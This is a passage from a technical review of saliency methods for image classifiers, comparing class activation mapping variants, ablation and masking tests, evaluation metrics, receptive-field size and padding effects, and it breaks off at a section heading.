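The same point weakens a claim by Muhammad and Yeasin. They show two photographs altered almost invisibly to make VGG-16 mislabel them. Eigen-CAM's maps barely changed, so they infer that such alterations mainly affect the layers after the feature map. But a change in the feature map could switch the class without moving the region of strongest activity, and Eigen-CAM's map would not show it.

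### Decomposing gradients, and the size of a cell

SVD-Fusion CAM, the new method in the 2026 paper, requires naming a class. It takes the derivatives of that class's score with respect to each activation, arranges them in a matrix of the same shape as A, and applies SVD. It keeps the first few components, multiplies them by the activations, sums over the channels and drops negative values. It then combines the maps from a coarse and a finer layer. Its median lift was 1.71 on VOC and 2.31 on the brain scans.

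Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that the decomposition would change nothing at ResNet-50's last feature map, because a channel's derivative is the same at every cell there. So any improvement would have to come from earlier layers.

Earlier layers can help because they have finer grids, and a map can't show more detail than the grid it comes from. The pituitary tumours in the brain scans covered 1.4% of the image on average, or 0.9 cells of the last layer's 8 × 8 grid. With that layer alone, the map's brightest point fell inside the tumour in 7.3% of scans. Adding a 30 × 30 layer raised this to 27.7%. The researchers estimate that the last layer is enough only if the target covers at least four cells, or about 8% of the photograph on ResNet-50's 7 × 7 grid. The same limit applies to methods that ignore the class.

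### Splitting the activity into non-negative parts

A photograph may contain several strong patterns, but Eigen-CAM's map shows only one. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) separates them by approximating A as the product of two matrices, H and W, that have no negative entries. Each row of W is a pattern of channels, and the matching column of H maps where that pattern occurs. The user chooses the number of patterns, k.

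PCA can also produce several patterns, but they generally contain negative values that cancel one another, so a single pattern is hard to interpret. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison in which non-negative factorisation gave more interpretable concepts than PCA or k-means clustering.

In the four-cell example, k = 2 gives the patterns (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with the maps (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 3, 3). This finds both regions but doesn't identify which one is the object. With k = 1, the result is the same as Eigen-CAM's, so the dog is missing from the map. Collins and colleagues warn that a single pattern can correspond to the background.

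They nonetheless tested k = 1, a single pattern, on photographs from VOC 2007, factorising all the photographs of one class together. The boxes were correct for 42.9% of photographs, against 42.0% for the best earlier method. Larger values of k split objects into parts. In photographs of a gymnast, one pattern covered most of her body, two separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and the fourth picked out the beam.

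Kolouri, Martin and Hoffmann, in *Explaining Distributed Neural Activations via Unsupervised Learning*, a paper from HRL Laboratories, went on to group such regions across photographs. Their input is a photograph and a trained VGG-19, and their output is a list of counts:

1. Factor the last feature map into five or seven non-negative components, with a penalty that favours compact ones.
2. Enlarge each component to the size of the photograph and use a blob detector to find patches.
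3. For each patch, average every channel at five depths of the network, which gives 1,472 numbers.
4. Cluster the patches from all the training photographs by these numbers.
5. For a new photograph, count how many of its patches belong to each cluster.

They use "distributed" to mean spread over several layers, which differs from both senses distinguished earlier. They tested whether the counts could be used to classify photographs.

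| Accuracy | Counts alone | VGG-19 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six classes related to driving | 81.9% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| 196 car models | 57.2% | 62.5% | 73.2% |

The patches evidently carry much information about the class. The counts improved a stronger network less, raising ResNet-50's accuracy on the driving photographs from 91.1% to 92.0%. But the test did not measure whether the patches lay on objects, and Kolouri and colleagues did not compare them with randomly chosen patches. Some clusters contained wheels and hats, but another contained stretches of road, which could help identify a pothole without being part of one.

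### When strong activity is a poor guide

Photographs with several objects cause the most obvious failures. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested SCDA in a follow-up paper, *Unsupervised Object Discovery and Co-Localization by Deep Descriptor Transforming*. SCDA's boxes were correct for 83.2% of photographs in a collection with one main object per picture, but for only 29.5% and 34.5% in two editions of VOC. In one photograph from the bicycle class, SCDA selected the bicycle, a person and a sign. A box around all three counts as an error in this test, although each may be an object with strong activity.

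They applied PCA to the cells of many photographs that share an object, and kept the cells with a positive value on the first component. This raised the scores to 88.1%, 46.9% and 49.4%. For six kinds of object outside the network's 1,000 classes, including rakes and wheelchairs, 69.1% of boxes were correct, compared with 37.8% for SCDA. Objects can therefore be located even when the network has no output for their class. But someone must first gather photographs of the same kind of object, which supplies much the same information as a class label.

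A less visible problem is that a channel's strength is partly arbitrary. Suppose the third channel in the four-cell example had values three times as large and output weights a third as large. Every class score and every CAM would stay the same, but the cells' averages across channels would change from 2, 1, 1 and 1 to 2, 3, 3 and 3, and averaging would select the grass instead of the dog. Two networks that always produce the same class scores can therefore differ in which region is most active.

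When one of these methods finds the object, it shows that the object stands out in the overall activity, but not that the selected cells hold the object's class. Karjauv applied ResNet-50's output layer to single cells, and the right class ranked first in only 33.7% of those that overlapped the object's box. The cells that weren't selected may also hold the class. In 34.5% of photographs, the right class ranked first in at least one cell outside the box, and in two other CNNs this happened in about 55%.

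## What does removing cells and channels, or keeping one cell alone, show?

Karjauv applied the output layer to single cells and often found the right class outside the object's box. In other gradient-free tests, a researcher changes part of the feature map or the photograph, runs the network from that point, and compares the outputs. Removing a part tests whether it is necessary for the output, and keeping only that part tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give opposite results, but for the last feature map of a network like ResNet-50 they are the same test.

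### Three tests and their cost

Byun and Lee (2022), in *Recipro-CAM*, keep one cell at a time:

1. Run the network once and store a late feature map.
2. Keep the vector in one cell and set all the other cells to zero.
3. Run the remaining layers and record the probability of the chosen class.
4. Repeat this for every cell, arrange the probabilities on the grid, and rescale them to run from 0 to 1.

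Ablation-CAM, which Desai and Ramaswamy introduced in 2020, removes one channel at a time. Let S be the class score for the intact feature map, and S_k the score after setting channel k to zero in every cell. Feng, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Cluster-CAM*, give the weight of channel k as:

α_k = (S − S_k) / S

The map's value at each cell is the sum of the channel values there, each multiplied by its weight. A ReLU then sets negative totals to zero.

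Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, change the photograph instead. They enlarge a channel's map to the size of the photograph, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and multiply the photograph by it. Only the places where the channel responds strongly stay clearly visible. If c_k is the class score of this masked photograph minus the score of a baseline image, the channel's weight is:

α_k = exp(c_k) / [exp(c_1) + … + exp(c_C)]

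The weights then combine the channels into a map, as in Ablation-CAM. For ResNet-50's last feature map, the three methods need these forward passes after the first one:

| Method | What changes | Passes | Layers run each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipro-CAM | All cells but one become zero | 49 | Those after the feature map |
| Ablation-CAM | One channel becomes zero | 2,048 | Those after the feature map |
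| Score-CAM | One channel's map masks the photograph | 2,048 | All |

Score-CAM tests the effect of pixels rather than of the feature map. Suppose a channel responds to dogs' heads but has an output weight of zero for "dog". Removing it from the last feature map leaves the dog score unchanged, so Ablation-CAM gives it no weight. Score-CAM may give it a large weight, because the visible head can still raise the dog score through other channels. Score-CAM's formula also makes every weight positive, so a channel that counts against the class can't darken the map. Subtracting the baseline score has no effect, because it divides the numerator and denominator by the same number.

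On one graphics card, Byun and Lee measured 13.8 milliseconds per photograph for Recipro-CAM, 16.0 for Grad-CAM and 2,039.7 for Score-CAM. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found Score-CAM only about eight times slower than gradient-based methods, so the slowdown varies a lot with the set-up. Feng and colleagues reduce it by grouping similar channels and masking the photograph once per group. Another reason to avoid gradients, Byun and Lee point out, is that software for running finished networks, such as ONNX and OpenVINO, often can't supply them.

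### When the cell tests give the same map as CAM

In a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, keeping a cell and removing it both lead back to the class activation map. With h₁ to h_N for the vectors in the cells, w for the class's output weights and b for its constant, the class score is:

S = b + (w · h₁ + … + w · h_N) / N

If only cell i remains, all the other terms in the sum become zero. If only cell i is removed, its own term becomes zero and the rest stay:

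score with only cell i = b + (w · h_i) / N

score without cell i = S − (w · h_i) / N

The value of the CAM at cell i is w · h_i. Keeping only cell i gives a score equal to this value divided by N, plus the constant b. Removing only cell i lowers the score by the CAM value divided by N. Rescaling each map by its minimum and maximum removes the factor 1/N and the constant b, so all three maps become identical.

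The four-cell example from the discussion of CAM shows this for class A, which has a score of 1 and a constant of 0.

| | CAM | Score with only this cell | Score without this cell | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 8 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell 4 | −4 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

Running these tests on class scores at ResNet-50's last feature map therefore adds nothing to what the output weights give. The tests can add something if the head is nonlinear, if they measure probabilities instead of scores, or if they change an earlier layer.

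Recipro-CAM records each class's probability when only one cell is kept. With only cell 1 kept, class A scores 2 and class B scores 0.5, so the softmax gives A a probability of 82% and B 18%. For cells 2, 3 and 4, A's probabilities are 38%, 38% and 18%, and B's are 62%, 62% and 82%. B's CAM was flat, with a score of 2 in every cell, but its Recipro-CAM map is brightest in cell 4, which contains evidence against A. A Recipro-CAM map at this layer depends only on differences between class scores, so adding the same weights to every class can't change it, although this can change the shape of a CAM.

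These probabilities don't show how confident the network would be if the whole image looked like that cell. In ResNet-50, the pooling step still divides by 49, so a cell with a score of 30 for "dog" adds only about 0.6 to the class score. If all 1,000 classes were otherwise tied, the probability of "dog" would rise from 0.10% to 0.18%. The final rescaling stretches such small differences over the full range of brightness. Karjauv's test skips the pooling step, so the cell's score isn't reduced in this way.

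The equivalence does not hold at an earlier layer. ResNet-50's 14 × 14 feature map has 196 cells, and three more blocks follow it. Their 3 × 3 convolutions mix a kept cell with the zeros around it, and their ReLUs prevent the effects of different cells from simply adding up.

### How Ablation-CAM weights a channel

Removing channels also has a simple result if the head is linear. Let m_k be the mean of channel k over the cells, and w_k its output weight. The class score is b plus the sum of w_k × m_k over all channels. Setting channel k to zero removes exactly one term, so:

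α_k = w_k × m_k / S

One multiplication per channel can therefore replace the 2,048 passes. Dividing by S only rescales the map, unless S is negative, when it also reverses every sign.

CAM weights channel k by w_k alone, so Ablation-CAM gives relatively more weight than CAM to channels with a high average activation. In the bird photograph that Bae and colleagues describe, the head and body channels contribute almost equally to the class score, but the head's peak in the CAM is more than four times as bright as the body's. In the Ablation-CAM map, the peaks before division by S are about 6.5 for the head and 5.9 for the body.

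This could help someone who wants to outline the whole bird. But the activations enter the calculation twice, once in the weight and once in the map, so the cells' values no longer add up to the class score. The map also depends on each channel's arbitrary scale, as a plain average over channels does. If one channel's values tripled and its output weights were divided by three, its contribution to the Ablation-CAM map would triple.

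### Needed or enough

When the head is nonlinear, removing a cell and keeping it can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose two cells send values a and b to a later layer, and both values are 1. The layer might combine them in either of these ways:

| | min(1, a + b) | max(0, a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cells present | 1 | 1 |
| Only one cell present | 1 | 0 |
| Neither cell present | 0 | 0 |

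If the score is min(1, a + b) and a and b are each at least 1, either cell alone produces the full score. Removing just one cell therefore changes nothing, and a map of score drops is blank. The information is stored redundantly, as when a dog's head and tail are each sufficient evidence for "dog".

When the score is max(0, a + b − 1), neither cell is enough on its own, so a map made by keeping one cell at a time is blank. Yet removing either cell reduces the score to zero. The two cells store the information jointly, as when the network recognises an object only from a combination of two parts. Both functions are simple enough for a single ReLU to compute.

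A blank map can therefore have different causes. A cell may contain the class even if removing it has no effect, and the network may depend on a cell that has no effect alone. A positive result from keeping one cell alone shows only that the cell is enough for this network's later layers when all other cells are set to zero.

A gradient map misses the redundant cells just as single removals do, because min(1, a + b) has saturated at a = b = 1.

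Cells can also look redundant in ResNet-50, despite its linear output layer, if we record the label instead of the score. Suppose two cells each add 3 to the margin of "dog" over "cat", and the rest of the grid subtracts 2. The total margin is 4. Removing either cell leaves a margin of 1, so the label stays "dog". Removing both leaves −2, and the label changes to "cat". Someone who checked only the label after removing each cell separately would conclude that neither mattered.

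### Why choosing a region cell by cell can fail

A 7 × 7 grid has about 563 trillion subsets of cells, too many to test them all. A common shortcut is greedy selection, which makes the best single change at each step. It can start with an empty region and add cells, or start with the full grid and delete them.

When storage is redundant, deleting cells one at a time from the full grid can miss some of the cells that hold the information. If the score is min(1, a + b), deleting the first cell doesn't lower it, but the second cell then becomes essential, so the procedure returns only the second cell. If it had deleted the second cell first, it would have returned only the first. Either cell is enough for the class, but neither is the only place where the information is stored. Ranking the cells by their separate score drops does worse, because both drops are zero and neither cell is selected.

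Building a region from empty, one cell at a time, fails when cells store information jointly. Suppose the score is max(0, a + b − 1) + 0.1c, where a, b and c are three cells that each have a value of 1 when included and 0 otherwise. Adding a or b alone gains nothing, so the procedure picks c. At the next step, adding either a or b still doesn't raise the score, so the procedure stops at 0.1 out of a possible 1.1. Deleting cells from the full grid would have worked here, because removing a or b lowers the score by 1, while removing c lowers it by only 0.1.

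Testing pairs would catch both of these cases. For 49 cells there are 1,176 pairs, which is few enough to test, but information stored jointly in three or more cells could still be missed. *EXP-CAM* (2025) describes an alternative that optimises a whole mask at once, rewarding masks that keep the network's decision and penalising their area, among other terms. It can adjust several places together, which greedy selection can't. But the area penalty favours dropping one of two redundant regions, so a small mask is not evidence that the rest of the image lacks the class.

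### What the published comparisons measure

Most comparisons of these methods multiply the photograph by the map and check how well the network still recognises the class. Average Drop is the mean percentage fall in the class's probability, with any rise counted as zero. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) tested a "Fake-CAM" that is 1 everywhere except for a zero in the top-left corner. This map explains nothing, but it gets a nearly perfect Average Drop because it leaves the photograph almost intact.

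They propose a combined score, ADCC, which also penalises large maps and rewards coherent ones. A map is coherent if the method produces a similar map from the masked photograph. Byun and Lee added Recipro-CAM to their results for the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs.

| ResNet-50 | Average Drop (lower is better) | Complexity, or size of map (lower is better) | Coherency (higher is better) | ADCC (higher is better) |
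|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 33.0 | 22.2 | 82.8 | 75.3 |
| Score-CAM | 8.6 | 42.1 | 98.1 | 78.1 |
| Recipro-CAM | 15.7 | 32.9 | 96.7 | 80.8 |

Recipro-CAM's ADCC was 1.8 to 5.1 points higher than Score-CAM's on five of six networks and 1.4 points lower on VGG-16. On ResNet-50, it was higher because Recipro-CAM's maps were smaller, although Score-CAM's masks preserved more of the network's confidence. Two other tests delete or restore pixels in order of their brightness in the map. On ResNet-50, the two methods scored nearly the same on these tests, with 13.3 each for deletion, and 55.4 for Recipro-CAM and 54.2 for Score-CAM for insertion, where higher is better.

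In ResNet-50, every step from the last block's output to the class scores is linear, so masking cells there can't reveal anything that Grad-CAM's weights don't already contain. The gap between Recipro-CAM and Grad-CAM therefore probably comes from the softmax and the display steps, not from testing cells directly. Grad-CAM blacks out every cell with negative evidence, while Recipro-CAM's rescaling blacks out only the lowest cell, so more of the photograph stays visible and the class is easier to recognise.

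The test procedure also affects how much the methods differ. Wang and colleagues tested VGG-16 on 2,000 photographs, hiding half the pixels, and reported an Average Drop of 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. Poppi and colleagues got 26.1% and 66.4% for the same network, a gap more than twice as wide. For this reason, Eshghi and colleagues avoid pooling figures from incompatible protocols in their review.

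These scores don't show which map is right when two disagree. Byun and Lee show a photograph of a spoonbill and some mallards that ResNet-50 labelled "pelican". Recipro-CAM and Grad-CAM highlighted the beak, while Score-CAM was brightest on the lake. Byun and Lee call the highlight on the lake incorrect, but water could well be evidence for "pelican". Covering the water and measuring the pelican score would have been a more direct check.

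### Which late layer to map

Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer, whereas a later method, LayerCAM, combines several layers (*Region-CAM*, 2025). Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) give evidence in *CASE* that even a small change of layer can matter. For each photograph, they compared the brightest 5% of pixels in two maps, one for the network's most likely class and one for its second most likely class. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%.

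On ResNet-50, Score-CAM passed, but Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM failed. On DenseNet-201, another CNN, the result depended on the layer:

| DenseNet-201 | Last convolution | Normalisation layer before pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Passed | Failed |
| Ablation-CAM | Passed | Failed |
| Score-CAM | Passed | Passed |
| CASE, their own gradient-based method | Passed | Passed |

Williamson and colleagues attribute this to sparsity. They counted fewer than 20 active channels per class after the last convolution and around 1,050 after the normalisation layer. They infer that the last convolution holds a small set of highly selective features.

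The counts are weak evidence for this inference because the layers differ greatly in size. In the standard DenseNet-201, the last convolution produces 32 channels, which the network appends to 1,888 earlier ones before normalisation. Fewer than 20 channels could therefore still be over half of the last convolution's output, while 1,050 is 55% of the 1,920 normalised channels. A map from the last convolution also leaves out 98% of the channels that the output layer uses. It may separate two classes more clearly while accounting for only a small part of either score.

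The maps for the two most likely classes can overlap heavily for good reason, since the classes may be similar breeds of dog, with evidence for both in the same cells. The maps also have little room to differ, because 5% of the photograph is only about two and a half cells on a 7 × 7 grid. In another test, Williamson and colleagues hid the brightest 5% of pixels and measured the fall in ResNet-50's confidence. Confidence fell by 0.134 for Ablation-CAM, 0.135 for Score-CAM and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, so the gradient-free methods had no advantage on this test.

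The feature map that enters the pooling step is the natural choice for dividing up a class score, because the output layer's only input comes from it. Earlier layers have finer grids, but a saliency map made from one of them depends on how the method handles the nonlinear layers in between.

### A gradient map that failed a noise test

A gradient-free test can also check a gradient map. Cohen and Gilmore (2026) did this in *ConwayNet* with networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Some of the networks had a fixed rule, adapted from Conway's Game of Life, in which each unit's neighbours regulate its output. They tried the rule in a small CNN and in a fully connected network with ten hidden layers. The gradient maps for both architectures were brighter on the digit than on the background.

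They then replaced the digit's pixels with random noise and, in a separate test, replaced an equal number of background pixels.

| Accuracy | Noise on the digit | Noise on the background |
|---|---|---|
| CNN with the rule | 60.5% | 96.3% |
| CNN without the rule | 74.4% | 67.0% |
| Fully connected network with the rule | 85.3% | 79.8% |

The noise test matched the gradient map for the CNN with the rule but not for the fully connected network, where noise on the background did more damage. Cohen and Gilmore traced the mismatch to the fixed rule, which gives the gradient a second route back to the pixels. Blocking this route in the fully connected network reduced the average gradient per pixel from about 0.04 to 4 × 10⁻¹³, so the bright digit in the map came from a sensitivity built into the rule rather than from anything the network had learned to rely on. In the CNN, blocking the same route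 increased the map's emphasis on the digit.

The mismatch was milder in the CNN without the rule. Its gradients were about three times as strong on the digit as on the background, but noise in the background hurt it more than noise on the digit.

The noise test also has a weakness, because noise on a black background adds marks that the network could treat as parts of a digit. If accuracy falls, the cause may be these marks rather than the loss of useful information in the background. The test can still expose a misleading gradient map, but it doesn't locate the information about the digit.

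### Is zero the right replacement?

Setting activations to zero raises a similar problem. *Circuit Breaking* (2023), a paper on language models, warns that zero can be such an unusual value at some points in a network that it acts as a strong signal itself. If the class score then falls, the cause may be the missing information or the unusual value.

Researchers can replace an activation with its mean over many inputs or resample it, using its value from a different input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds a third option, a constant chosen by optimisation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours means and resampled values because they keep the network closer to its normal activations. Both delete only the information that varies among the reference inputs, so the choice of inputs determines what the test removes. If every reference photograph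 contains a dog, the replacement values will still carry evidence for "dog".

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling probably the most principled choice, because every replacement is a set of activations that occurred naturally. Resampling can also give a different result from inserting the mean. Suppose the score is max(0, a + b − 1), where b = 0 and a is 0 in half of all photographs and 2 in the other half. Replacing a with its mean of 1 gives a score of 0. Replacing it with 0 and 2 in turn gives scores of 0 and 1, which average 0.5.

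The objection matters little when removing cells from ResNet-50's last feature map. Replacing h_i with a vector r lowers the class score by w · (h_i − r) / N. If r is the same for every cell, it shifts all the drops by the same amount, and the rescaled map doesn't change. Using a separate mean for each position would subtract the average CAM. This could be useful because it would reduce the brightness that arises only because photographers tend to centre their subjects.

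Ablation-CAM is more sensitive to the choice of replacement values. Replacing channel k with its usual values, which average μ_k, gives a weight proportional to w_k × (m_k − μ_k). A channel at its usual level then gets no weight, however much it adds to the score, and the weight of a channel below that level changes sign.

Experiments with nonlinear layers disagree about whether zeroing does more damage than substituting means. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeroing was too aggressive, because more of the language model had to be kept to maintain good performance. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that zeroing channels in CNNs trained on small photographs did significantly less damage than setting them to their means, even when each cell had its own mean.

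A plausible reason is that many CNN channels are at zero whenever their feature is absent, so later layers often receive zeros. Setting many channels to their means instead simulates the weak presence of many features at once. That zeroing does less damage doesn't prove it is the better replacement, though, because the purpose is to remove information, not to preserve accuracy. Given this uncertainty, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments on language models with means instead of zeros.

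The objection applies more strongly to Recipro-CAM than to single removals, because Recipro-CAM sets 48 of ResNet-50's 49 cells to zero. Byun and Lee also tried a softer mask that fades out over the neighbouring cells, and ResNet-50's ADCC barely changed, from 80.8 to 81.0. But they applied the masks at the end of the network, where the result of pooling doesn't depend on how the cells are arranged. In an earlier layer, the convolutions would be applied to a single active cell surrounded by zeros, a pattern that an ordinary photograph is unlikely to produce.

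## Does a bright cell mean that the object lies at that place in the image?

The last step in making every heat map is to stretch the grid of importance values over the photograph. Programs usually do this by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the values in the nearest cells. A viewer who sees a bright patch on a dog's head then concludes that the network used the head.

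Zhang and Günther (2026) point out in *FAME* that this step wrongly treats each cell as depending only on the pixels beneath it. How much this matters depends on how far a cell's receptive field extends and which pixels in it influence the cell most.

### How far the receptive field extends

One can calculate the size of a receptive field from the width of each layer's filters and their stride, the number of positions a filter moves at a time. Yang, An and Xu (2022), in *Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification*, give the rule:

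K_l = K_{l−1} + (k_l − 1) × S_{l−1}

S_l = S_{l−1} × s_l

Here k_l and s_l are the filter width and stride of layer l. K_l is the width of a cell's receptive field in pixels, and S_l is the distance in pixels between the centres of neighbouring cells' receptive fields. In the first layer, K and S equal the filter's width and stride.

The first equation holds because a filter of width k covers k adjacent cells in the previous layer. One cell has a receptive field of K_{l−1} pixels, and each of the other k − 1 cells extends the filter's receptive field by S_{l−1} pixels.

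In ResNet-50, the layers that widen a cell's receptive field are the first convolution, the max pooling layer after it, and one 3 × 3 convolution in each of the 16 blocks. The 1 × 1 filters do not widen it. In a common version of the network, the 3 × 3 convolution in the first block of each new grid size has a stride of 2.

| Part of ResNet-50 | Calculation | Receptive field | Stride so far |
|---|---|---|---|
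| First convolution, 7 × 7, stride 2 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Max pooling, 3 × 3, stride 2 | 7 + 2 × 2 | 11 | 4 |
| 3 blocks, 56 × 56 grid | 11 + 3 × 8 | 35 | 4 |
| 4 blocks, 28 × 28 grid | 35 + 8 + 3 × 16 | 91 | 8 |
| 6 blocks, 14 × 14 grid | 91 + 16 + 5 × 32 | 267 | 16 |
| 3 blocks, 7 × 7 grid | 267 + 32 + 2 × 64 | 427 | 32 |

Each cell in the last feature map has a receptive field 427 pixels wide, almost twice the width of the 224-pixel photograph, so it can in principle depend on every pixel or nearly every pixel. Even the top-left cell, whose receptive field is centred on the photograph's top-left pixel, misses only the last 10 rows and columns.

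Other versions of the network have still larger receptive fields. The software library released with *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) has a page, *receptive field*, that lists 483 pixels for a ResNet-50 with its strides in different places and 1,507 pixels for a 152-layer ResNet.

The usual heat map also sits about 16 pixels, or half a tile, too far to the right and too low. With equal padding on all sides, the receptive fields of ResNet-50's seven columns are centred at pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192. Enlarging the grid in the standard way instead centres the columns at about 16, 48, 80 and so on up to 208.

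### Most of the influence comes from near the centre

A pixel inside the receptive field can affect the cell, but the effect may be tiny. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the term "effective receptive field" for the area with substantial influence. It proves that, in many cases, influence follows a Gaussian (bell curve) that peaks at the centre, so the effective field takes up only a fraction of the full receptive field.

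The shape arises because central pixels have more paths through the network to a cell than outer pixels do. For example, with a single row of pixels and filters three pixels wide with equal weights, a cell after two layers depends on five pixels, which have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths to it. After three layers, a cell depends on seven pixels, which have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths.

The receptive field widens in proportion to the number of layers, but the bell curve widens only with the square root of that number. After 50 of these layers, the receptive field is 101 pixels wide, but about 95% of the paths start from the central 23 pixels. *Capacity allocation through neural network layers* (2019) derives the same Gaussian shape in a different way.

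Trained networks have ReLUs and unequal weights, so researchers also measure each pixel's influence on a cell. One method, described in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021), takes the derivative of the cell's activation with respect to every pixel, discards negative values, and adds up the results over many images.

In *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020), Kim, Koo and colleagues averaged such gradients for the last feature map of VGG-16. The average closely fitted a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 32 pixels horizontally and 33 vertically. The theoretical receptive field is 196 pixels wide by the rule above, so the influence is concentrated near the centre.

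Each cell in VGG-16's 14 × 14 grid has a tile of 16 × 16 pixels, but the image region that affects the cell is still much wider. Only about 4% of a Gaussian of the measured size falls inside the tile, so most of what affects a cell lies outside its tile, although usually not far outside.

Kim and colleagues propose enlarging the grid by spreading each cell's value over the photograph as a Gaussian of the measured size. They combined this with a separate weight for every cell, as in HiResCAM, and tested the maps by masking photographs from VOC 2007. The network's confidence fell by an average of 21.9%, compared with 46.6% for Grad-CAM. Much of this advantage arose because the new maps were wider and hid less of the photograph. When both methods kept exactly half of the pixels, confidence fell by 39.9% with the new maps and 47.9% with Grad-CAM.

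A wider blur more fairly shows how precisely a cell can locate anything. But it uses the same bell curve for every cell and photograph, so it can't show which nearby pixels a cell depended on in a particular photograph.

### Tracing single cells back to pixels

Zhang and Günther tried to find which parts of an individual photograph a cell depends on. They altered the photograph in up to 500 small steps, following the gradient, to push all the channel values in that cell towards zero. After some blurring, the pixels that changed most form a map of those parts.

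In a photograph of a bear, some cells in ResNet-101's last feature map depended mainly on a part such as the head or an ear, and others on much of the body and the background. Zhang and Günther also traced which areas of a photograph of a face in profile affected the top row of cells. These cells depended on fairly fixed areas in a shallow face-recognition network, but in two deeper networks they depended on the centre of the face instead of the area at their own position.

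Zhang and Günther conclude that stretching the grid over the photograph is unreliable in deep networks. Their pictures show displaced and uneven regions, but the pictures come from one ImageNet photograph and one face, and the paper gives no measure of how often or how far the regions shift. The method also scales each map to its own maximum, so a barely active cell gets as bright a map as a very active one. This could exaggerate the displacement for cells over plain background.

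They also used the method to map class scores on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Removing the 10% of pixels it ranked highest did more damage than removing Grad-CAM's (0.43 against 0.27), but at 50% Grad-CAM did slightly better (2.26 against 2.17). Going back to the pixels thus helped to find the few most important ones, but gave no advantage in choosing half of the image.

Another group measured misalignment on a whole test set, using networks that classify by prototypical parts. Such a network learns vectors called prototypes, and one prototype might represent the wing of one bird species. The network compares every prototype with every cell and keeps each prototype's highest similarity. To explain its answer, it stretches the similarities over the photograph and draws a box around the 10% of pixels with the highest values.

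Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether the match depends only on what is in the box:

1. Find the prototype with the strongest match in a photograph, and draw its box.
2. Change only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps designed to weaken the match as much as possible.
3. Run the network again, and compare the match, the box and the predicted class.

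If the match depended only on the pixels in the box, step 2 would not affect it. The results below are for the CUB birds. The change in the box is 100% minus the overlap between the old and new boxes.

| Network | Fall in strength of match | Change in box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet built on VGG-16 | 7.0% | 17.9% | 71.0% | 64.9% |
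| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPNet, trained for alignment | 1.7% | 8.5% | 76.5% | 74.0% |

All of these networks use a 34-layer ResNet except one, which is built on VGG-16. Sacha and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 did better because its receptive field is narrower.

The last row shows that training, as well as architecture, affects how much a match depends on pixels outside its region. To train this version, the researchers hid random patches of the photographs and penalised the network if masking everything outside a match's region changed the match. The filters kept the same widths and strides, so the theoretical receptive field stayed the same, but the match depended far less on pixels outside the region.

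The changes in step 2 are a worst case, and an ordinary change of background would probably have a smaller effect. The loss of accuracy is also an imperfect measure of misalignment, because some of the network's many prototypes may match parts of the bird outside the box.

### Padding gives cells information about their position

A 3 × 3 filter centred on an edge cell extends beyond the grid. Most CNNs therefore surround each feature map with a border of zeros, a technique called zero-padding. The zeros mark where the image ends, and later layers can carry that information inwards.

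Suppose a row of five cells all have the value 1, and each of two layers applies a filter that adds each cell to its two neighbours. With zero padding at both ends, the first layer gives 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, and the second gives 5, 8, 9, 8, 5. The input was uniform, but the values now depend on the distance to the nearest end.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for position information in networks trained on ImageNet. They froze each network and trained a single 3 × 3 convolution on features from five depths. The convolution had to produce the same map for every photograph, with values that rose steadily from left to right. They then measured the rank correlation between the predicted and correct maps.

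| Input to the readout | New photographs | Plain white images |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16 features | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-152 features | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The results for white images show that the readout did not infer position from the scene. Deeper features carried more information about position. When the readout used one depth of VGG-16 at a time, the correlation rose from 0.10 at the shallowest depth to 0.66 at the deepest.

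Removing the padding from VGG-16 lowered its correlation on photographs from 0.74 to 0.38. VGG-16 was trained with padding, so part of this drop could come from damage to its features. Adding padding to the readout that used only pixels gives cleaner evidence. It raised the correlation from 0.01 to 0.27, and a border two zeros wide raised it to 0.40.

A cell can therefore be bright partly because of its position in the grid rather than anything in the photograph. This may also be one reason a readout comes to rely on an image corner that contains no object.

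### An exact mapping and its costs

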